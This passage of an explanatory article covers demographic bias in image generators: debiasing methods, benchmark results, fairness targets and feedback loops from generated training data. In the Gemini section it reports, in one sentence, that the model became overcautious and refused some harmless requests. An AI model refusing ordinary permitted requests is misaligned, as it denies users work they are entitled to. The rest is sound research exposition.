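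Shen and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights and took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors. They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others, measuring the gap between the shares of men and women in the pictures. The average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from an 84/16 split to a 62/38 split. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average gap of about 0.10 by chance.

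Correcting bias in one attribute affected others. When the researchers targeted race alone, the racial gap fell from 0.42 to 0.12, but the gender gap rose to 0.74. Targeting both reduced the racial gap to 0.09 and the gender gap to 0.16, but the share of people classed as old, roughly 40 and over, fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. When they added a 25% target for this group, its share rose to 24.8%.

When debiasing changed only the text encoder, the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. However, the lead author found some unnatural faces, noisier cartoons and a less recognisable Snoop Dogg in pictures from a small set of general prompts. Training the image network too reduced the gender gap to 0.17, but it could also damage skin texture and produce people whom the classifier labelled as one gender but the lead author saw as another. Part of a better score can therefore come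 from images that exploit the classifier's errors.

### Steering during generation

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the guidance formula that steers the image towards one description and away from another, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the prompt contains a listed occupation, the software randomly picks a direction. Half the time it steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", and otherwise it does the opposite. The odds can be changed to target a different ratio, such as 70/30.

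The debiasing method used by Friedrich and colleagues requires control of the denoising process but no further training. They tested it on about 150 occupations, with 250 pictures each, and split the occupations into those with mostly women and those with mostly men in the training data. After debiasing, the median share of women in both groups was within four percentage points of 50%. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was hard to correct because the word also means a machine. The composition of the pictures mostly stayed the same.

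They also compared the uncorrected Stable Diffusion with its training data. They used CLIP to search LAION-5B for images that matched the wording of their prompts and found 1.83 million. The model's gender skew was larger than the data's for 56% of occupations, within four points of it for 22%, and smaller for 22%.

This fits the mixed pattern that Seshadri and colleagues found, but the percentages are approximate. With 250 generated pictures, a share near 50% will shift by more than four points by chance about a fifth of the time. CLIP's own biases could also have affected the search. The comparison also counts some reversals of the majority as amplification, such as a change from 55% women to 30%.

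### Adjusting the prompt's encoding with CLIP

In July 2026, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, introduced Text Embedding Steering (TES). It changes the numbers that represent the prompt while the model draws the picture:

1. The model makes a quick preview from each starting noise.
2. CLIP ranks the previews by how male or female the person looks. The program assigns half of them to each gender, and race works the same way with three groups.
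3. The program makes a small first adjustment to the prompt's encoding, early in the denoising process.
4. During steps 4 to 19 of 40, it estimates what the finished picture will look like. It uses CLIP to check the estimate against the assigned group and the original prompt, then adjusts the encoding again.

TES doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs access to them to calculate the adjustments. It also needs a batch of pictures to rank, so it can't balance a single picture for a single user.

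On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 pictures for each of six occupations, the imbalance score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. Generation took 37.29 seconds per picture instead of 3.19, and peak memory use rose from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. After about 40,000 pictures, the extra generation time would exceed the processor time Shen and colleagues used for fine-tuning, ignoring differences between processors.

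The evidence on picture quality is mixed. In the gender test, a standard measure of distance from real photographs improved from 259 to 226. But the real photographs came from FairFace, a collection designed to be demographically balanced, so a more balanced set of pictures could score better without looking more realistic. With differently worded prompts, the distance worsened from 275 to 304. That result is also hard to interpret because the test's baseline figures are identical to those given elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables.

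### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting requires only the ability to send text to the generator. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that works as follows:

1. A program identifies the main concept in a prompt such as "A full-color headshot of a doctor".
2. It asks a language model for the demographic distribution of that concept within a scope chosen by the user.
3. It writes versions of the prompt that name different groups.
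4. It samples from these versions according to the distribution and sends them to the generator.

If the distribution gives one group 30%, about 30 of every 100 prompts will name that group. The paper reports that this method shifted skin tones more than other methods that need no retraining, across occupations of different status, without reducing visual quality. It also worked for gender presentation.

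A simpler approach adds a phrase to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". In Shen and colleagues' tests, this reduced the gender gap only from 0.67 to 0.56, and the pictures' similarity to their prompts fell from 0.39 to 0.37.

Naming one attribute in a prompt can also change another in the images. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, for pictures of a tennis player, and 51% showed women. When the prompt specified a race, the share was 56% for White players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players. A prompt rewriter that used the four racial terms equally often would therefore reduce the share of women to about 38%.

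Language models that interpret or expand prompts can also introduce bias. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) tested eight image generators and found stronger demographic skew in those that use such a model. The developer's standing instructions to the language model contributed to the skew. The paper's correction, FairPro, has the system write fairness instructions for each prompt, which substantially reduced the disparities.

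### Comparing the corrections

Kim, Kim and Baik also report results for all four approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Method | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 | 29.31 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 29.34 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 | 28.79 |
| Sentence added to the prompt | 0.46 | 0.37 | 28.57 |
| TES | 0.09 | 0.14 | 28.68 |

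The match scores are from the gender test, in which Fair Diffusion made the imbalance slightly worse. It had worked well in its developers' own test on the same version of Stable Diffusion. The two tests used different occupations, and the later one had only six, so neither shows how the method would perform on prompts in general.

Luo and colleagues tested three corrections on a much broader range of prompts. BiasIG, published in April 2026, has 47,040 prompts covering occupations, personal characteristics and social relations. Some prompts name a group and others leave it open. The researchers generated eight pictures per prompt and used a vision-language model to label sex, race and age. For the open prompts, the score is

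S = ½ × (cos(p, q) + 1)

where p lists the groups' shares in the pictures and q lists their real-world shares. The real-world figures are US labour statistics for occupations and world population data for other prompts. A perfect match scores 100 on the paper's percentage scale. The score can't fall below 50 because shares are never negative.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Score | Reduction in the shortfall from 100 |
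|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.64 | – |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 92.29 | 42% |
| PreciseDebias (prompt rewriting) | 93.44 | 51% |

Luo and colleagues describe the efficacy of the debiasing methods as limited, with improvements of 2.9%, 6.5% and 7.8% over the uncorrected score. Those percentages look small partly because the scale starts at 50. Prompt rewriting removed about half of the shortfall from a perfect score, while Fair Diffusion left most of it. SDXL scored 89.32 without correction, slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Fair Diffusion.

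A method also scores lower on the benchmark if it produces an even split where the real-world shares are uneven. If women hold 5% of the jobs in an occupation, a generator that draws equal numbers of men and women scores 87.2 for gender, while one that draws only men scores 99.9. Fair Diffusion and the fine-tuned model were designed to produce even splits rather than match real-world shares, which partly explains their lower scores.

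A second measure tests whether a model treats positive and negative descriptions differently, for example by drawing too many White people as rich and too few as poor. A score above 50 indicates such an association, and a score below 50 indicates that the same group is over-represented under both descriptions. The corrections weakened these associations but did not remove them, reducing the score from 64.0 to between 55.9 and 58.3.

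### Changing the setting

A correction that works for a plain portrait may not work when the same person is doing something else. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a way to test how associations respond to such changes. For each of 92 occupations, it uses prompts with no setting, with a place and activity related to the job, and with an unrelated place and activity. A doctor might appear alone, examining a patient or exercising in a park. Four generators each made ten pictures for each of 1,656 prompts, or 66,240 in total.

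A vision-language model labelled the pictures for 30 attributes, including gender, clothing, tools and camera angle. The researchers measured how concentrated the labels were for each attribute, from 0 for an even spread to 1 if every picture had the same label. With all occupations combined, average concentration rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 with an unrelated setting. But it fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it separately for each occupation. Unrelated settings made different occupations look more alike but didn't strengthen each occupation's own stereotype on average.

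The gender of the people shown changed very little in the paper's main examples. All four generators drew women in 99% of their pictures of nurses, and the share varied by an average of 2.5 points between the three kinds of settings. Mechanics were men in 94% to 100% of pictures. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate persistent associations, so the examples don't represent a typical occupation.

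The four generators, FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, had none of the corrections described above. The results show that gender stereotypes can persist when the setting changes. To learn whether debiasing also persists, researchers would need to run the same prompts on corrected models.

Corrections can weaken on prompts worded differently from those used in training. Shen and colleagues tested their model, corrected for both race and gender, on 40 prompts with more varied wording, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The racial gap fell from 0.39 to 0.30, compared with a drop from 0.42 to 0.09 on prompts worded like those used in training. The gender gap was 0.32, twice as large as with the training wording. Corrections can also weaken when the sampler changes. For example, two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion drifted at other guidance scales.

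### Gemini and historical accuracy

Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Users soon shared images showing people of colour as German soldiers in 1943 and as US founding fathers. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in a company blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan wrote that a user asking for a football player might want a range of people, but a request for a particular kind of person or historical setting should produce an accurate picture. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

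In late August 2024, Google began letting users generate pictures of people again with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users writing in English. It did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or pictures of children. Google's later model cards don't include demographic results, so outsiders can't tell from them how well the company fixed the original problem.

The case shows a weakness in correcting every prompt that doesn't name a group. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify race or gender, but the date and country make some pictures much more accurate than others. A lookup table that responds to the word "soldier" would make the same mistake. Developers therefore need to test prompts for which varied pictures would be wrong as well as those for which the pictures lack variety, as OpenAI later did for GPT-4o with "the founding fathers".

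### Choosing the target

Using the training data as the target lets a developer remove the bias the model added without deciding what society should look like. This is the best argument for using it as a target, as it is for using it as a baseline. But the target then includes every imbalance from the web data and the company's filtering, and it depends on which captions the developer counts.

Real-world shares are a better target if people treat generated pictures as information about the world. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common different groups are. A generator that draws almost no female engineers could mislead people about engineering, and so could one that draws equal numbers of women and men. It is hard to decide which country and year the shares should come from. Luo and colleagues call their statistics practical proxies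 and don't present them as universal standards of fairness.

Supporters of an even split can reply that "an engineer" doesn't specify a gender, so neither gender should be the default. Workforce figures may also reflect past discrimination. Friedrich and colleagues argue that showing women and men in occupations dominated by the other gender could encourage young people to follow their interests.

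For race, however, an even split depends on how researchers divide people into groups. Shen and colleagues use four groups and put White, Middle Eastern and Latino people in the same one, so an even split gives the three together 25% of the pictures. TES uses three groups, so White people alone get a third. With the seven groups in the LAION-400M audit, they would get a seventh.

A model could meet separate targets for gender, race and age and still reproduce stereotypes, for example by drawing only young White women and old Black men. Shen and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying the age target within each combination of gender and race. Smith and colleagues found that researchers seldom justify their choice of target, and warned that a model can reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly.

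The argument for letting users choose the distribution is that no single one suits every purpose. A history teacher may want historically accurate proportions, while an advertiser may want to show a group more often than it appears in the workforce. Fair Diffusion lets users set the proportions, and *FairGen* (2025) accepts any target and treats the definition of fairness as outside its scope. But Friedrich and colleagues, who developed Fair Diffusion, acknowledge that a user could also deliberately make the bias worse.

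Even when users can choose a target distribution, the company still has to set a default for someone who types "an engineer" and chooses nothing. *Who Defines Fairness?* records the intended distribution, so an auditor can measure how far the images depart from it. A company could record its default the same way and state how large a departure it accepts. Outsiders could then judge the choice of target separately from how well the correction works.

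## Generated images in the next training set

A model's pictures can affect later models, because people post them on the web, where dataset builders collect them along with photographs. If every model slightly exaggerates a correlation in its training data, and its pictures are used to train the next one, the exaggeration could grow with each round.

Suppose that women appear in 60% of the training images of an occupation, so the odds of a woman are 60/40 = 1.5. Each generator multiplies these odds by 1.2, and the next generator learns only from its pictures. After n rounds, the share of women is

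share = 1.5 × 1.2ⁿ / (1 + 1.5 × 1.2ⁿ)

| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, odds multiplied by 1.2 (%) | 60 | 64 | 72 | 79 | 90 | 98 |
| Women, exact reproduction (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first round adds only four percentage points, which an audit of 200 pictures could easily miss. A generator that reproduces its data exactly causes no systematic increase, however often the cycle repeats, but the share stays at 60% only if each round has a very large number of pictures. With 1,000 pictures per round, chance would typically move the share up or down by about 5 points after 10 rounds and 15 after 100.

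A factor of 1.2 is realistic in at least one case. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, a 2026 study of medical images, researchers repeatedly trained generators on generated images. The share of patients who were men rose from 53% in the real images to 70% by the fourth generation, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.2 in each generation.

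### How much of the web is generated?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of generated images in a current web-scale dataset. The available figures for the web as a whole cover only text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Pew Research Center also measures only the body text of pages.

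Generated pictures are common in some image sources. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a photographer's count of more than 300 million such images, uploaded in three years. But a stock library that sells generated pictures isn't a good guide to the rest of the web.

Some developers add generated data on purpose. The model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, quoted in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), lists synthetic data among its training sources without giving an amount.

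### Feedback through labels

Models can also influence later training data by labelling real photographs. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this using the example of an image-tagging model. Some people tag their photos by hand and others accept the model's tags. The developer later trains a new version on both. The same could happen when developers use models to write captions for training images, as Google did for Imagen 4.

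In Taori and Hashimoto's set-up, each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model. The developer keeps all the earlier data and trains a new model on the enlarged dataset. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of its predictions is, on average, within δ of the bias in its training labels. This has to hold for any labelling of the same kind of pictures, because the labels change from round to round.

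Calibration limits how far the feedback can go. Let b be the model's long-run bias above that of the original human labels. Model-labelled examples eventually make up k/(m + k) of the dataset, so the dataset's own excess is b × k/(m + k). The model can add at most δ to this:

b ≤ b × k/(m + k) + δ, and therefore b ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

Taori and Hashimoto proved that this limit holds in every round, provided δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The total exaggeration is at most twice δ if people supply half of the new labels, and at most five times δ if they supply a fifth.

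The same arithmetic applies to the opening example. A generator that multiplies the odds of showing a woman by 1.2 raises the share of women by at most 4.6 percentage points above the share in its training data. If half of each new batch consists of fresh photographs with 60% women, the generator's share levels off at about 68% instead of approaching 100%. If only a fifth of the batch is fresh photographs, it levels off at about 77%.

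Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit using CIFAR pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The classifiers also became more accurate as the dataset grew, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

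They attribute this stability to earlier findings about classifiers that fit their training data completely. When such a classifier can't tell certain pictures apart, it tends to assign them labels in about the same proportions as in the training data. It therefore behaves more like a sampler than like the classifier that labels every uncertain picture "woman".

The results for activities were much worse. Taori and Hashimoto used the imSitu photographs and the type of model from the 2017 study, and looked at activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people. Women's average share was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds, it was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied half. With a δ of about 20 points, even the lower of the theory's two upper limits is 40 points above the data, or 110%, so the theory doesn't restrict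 the share here. Activities with mostly men shifted further towards men.

The first model added 20 points of this exaggeration before any feedback, and the next 16 rounds together added five to seven more. Reducing the first model's error would therefore have helped more than keeping its labels out of later datasets.

Image generators draw samples instead of choosing one best answer, which should make them more stable, but strong guidance can still exaggerate a skew. Network depth also matters. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained diffusion models on digits that were 90% sixes and 10% nines. The smallest model roughly preserved this ratio, while deeper ones tended to exaggerate it.

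### Replacing photographs with generated pictures

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested one round of feeding generated images back into training data. They used the captions from two datasets as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the original images with the generated ones and trained new models on each version.

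The researchers trained OpenCLIP on the web dataset CC3M, which had about 2.8 million usable image-caption pairs, with varying shares of generated images. They compared how well the model found pictures of different groups from their captions, how tightly it clustered each group's pictures, and how readily it matched them to a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person". About half of the 12 comparisons showed no clear trend. As the share of generated images rose, the gap between age groups in how well the model found their pictures widened, while the gender gap narrowed. The gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed about the same.

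They also trained two captioning models on COCO and used LIC to measure how much the captions leaked about gender and skin tone:

| Generated images (%) | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
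| 100 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Only ClipCap's skin-tone score rose fairly consistently. The Transformer model's gender score more than doubled when 20% of the images were generated, but it was lower when all the images were generated than when none were. Caption quality fell sharply for both models once no real photographs remained.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the original datasets may already have been as skewed as Stable Diffusion. COCO, for example, has more than twice as many pictures of men as of women. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, which could have made gender and age harder to learn. Chen and colleagues warn developers not to rely on this, since newer generators may draw faces properly.

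The choice of prompts probably matters too. Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification when they used training captions as prompts, since most of those captions revealed gender. Chen and colleagues assume that people's prompts resemble dataset captions, but someone who types "an engineer" gives the generator much more room to add its own bias. Their experiment may therefore understate what happens with pictures posted online.

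### Repeating the cycle

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied a much harsher case in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained a chain of generators, each on images from the previous generator, and a chain of classifiers, each on generated images labeled by the previous classifier. In the main tests, they added no original data after the first generation.

On CelebA, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated faces. The images had become useless for training a classifier within one to five generations, so this was part of a general collapse and not just a growing gender skew. On FairFace, the images also deteriorated, but the groups stayed balanced. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group or label will come to dominate.

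An even mix of original and generated data slowed the decline considerably. Another attempted correction was to choose training batches with equal numbers of every combination of group and label. In most tests, the program chose each batch from a pool only 25% larger than the batch, and it filled any shortage with randomly chosen pictures. Applied to the generators, this method preserved more of the balance on all four datasets, but it could not restore groups that the generators had almost stopped producing. On FairFace, large differences between racial groups remained.

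Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, kept the original pictures in the training set throughout. They added generated images from at most the last three generations and filtered out low-quality ones. They then measured how much classifiers' accuracy differed between subgroups, over ten generations for coloured digits and CIFAR pictures.

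For the digits, an initial colour bias did not make the gaps grow much faster. On CIFAR, some gaps between subgroups narrowed for networks trained from scratch, although one small network lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet more often became both less accurate and less fair. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each generation multiplies bias by a factor that can be above or below 1, depending on the data, the generator and the classifier. They didn't measure the factor's components, so the formula can't predict how bias will change with a new dataset.

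### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how much generated material they use and whether any original data remains:

| Study | Generated or model-labelled data | Original data | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto, activities | 50% or 80% of new labels | Kept, with more added | 16 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20% to 100% of images | Captions kept, images replaced | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, digits and CIFAR | Added to the originals | Kept | 10 |
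| Wyllie and colleagues, faces, main test | 100% | Used only at the start | 5 to 10 |

Fresh original data pulls each new model back towards the starting proportions, so a test without it shows the worst case. The web is unlikely to reach that point, because people will keep uploading photographs. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) mathematically analyses repeated training on a mix of original and generated data, and finds that models can keep improving if enough good original content arrives. Better data collection can also reduce bias over time, but skewed original data will keep passing on its bias.

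The mix of generators also matters. Wyllie and colleagues took all the generated data from the previous model in the chain, whereas the web has pictures from many models. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested eight generators on neutral faces. Four generated mostly men, two generated more than 80% women, and two were fairly balanced. In such a mixture, the gender skews could partly cancel out, but not for an occupation that nearly every generator associates with the same gender, such as nursing.

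People also choose which pictures to post, and dataset builders choose which to keep. If users prefer attractive faces, as Mannering and colleagues found, the posted pictures will be more skewed than the generator's full output. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to process its prompts, so its pictures may match their captions unusually well, and a CLIP filter could then favour them over photographs. This effect is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

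Deliberate selection of generated images can instead reduce bias. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) describes generating pictures of under-represented combinations, such as blond men, and training a classifier on a balanced set before training it on the biased photographs.

### Checking a new dataset

An auditor first needs to estimate how many of the images are generated, and watermarks can identify some of them. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that a check for the invisible SynthID watermark found it in 36 of 200 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and in none of the real pictures. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark when many of the generated pictures were posted. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a picture is generated, but failing to find one is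 little evidence that it is real.

Detectors that examine the picture itself miss many newer generated images. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detectors on pictures from 2023 to 2025. The share of generated images they caught fell over that period, while false alarms stayed fairly stable. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), all ten detector set-ups did worse on images that had circulated online than on standard tests.

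If the auditor knows a detector's error rates, they can correct the count:

generated share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a dataset and wrongly flags 5% of real images. If it catches 60% of generated images, their estimated share of the dataset is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05) = 27%. If it catches only 40%, the estimate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 43%. Because the estimate depends on the catch rate, the auditor needs to measure that rate on a recent test set with images from current generators.

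The auditor next counts each group under each task label, separately for generated pictures, recent photographs and photographs from before image generators became common. If women make up 25% of the engineers in recent photographs and 10% in generated pictures, adding the generated pictures strengthens the skew. An auditor who compared only old and new datasets could mistake this effect for a change in who works as an engineer or who posts photographs. Deleting every flagged picture could also change the balance, as OpenAI's safety filter did, so the auditor should repeat the count afterwards.

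A developer can test whether generated images affect a model by training two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one with the suspected generated images replaced by photographs. Repeating each training run several times would show whether the difference between the models exceeds ordinary variation. This is expensive at web scale, but running the comparison on smaller models could reveal a problem early.

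Bias amplification has to be measured against the same baseline in every generation. In the opening example, the fourth generator learns from data with 72% women and produces images with 76%, an increase of about four points over its own training data but 16 over the original photographs. Wyllie and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem, in which each classifier seemed almost perfectly accurate and fair when judged by its predecessor's labels, even as results on the original data got worse. A developer therefore needs to keep a set of original photographs with human labels for testing every new model.

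Ordinary quality scores cannot replace this test. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on generated biographies and found that differences between demographic groups grew while the models were still getting better at predicting text.
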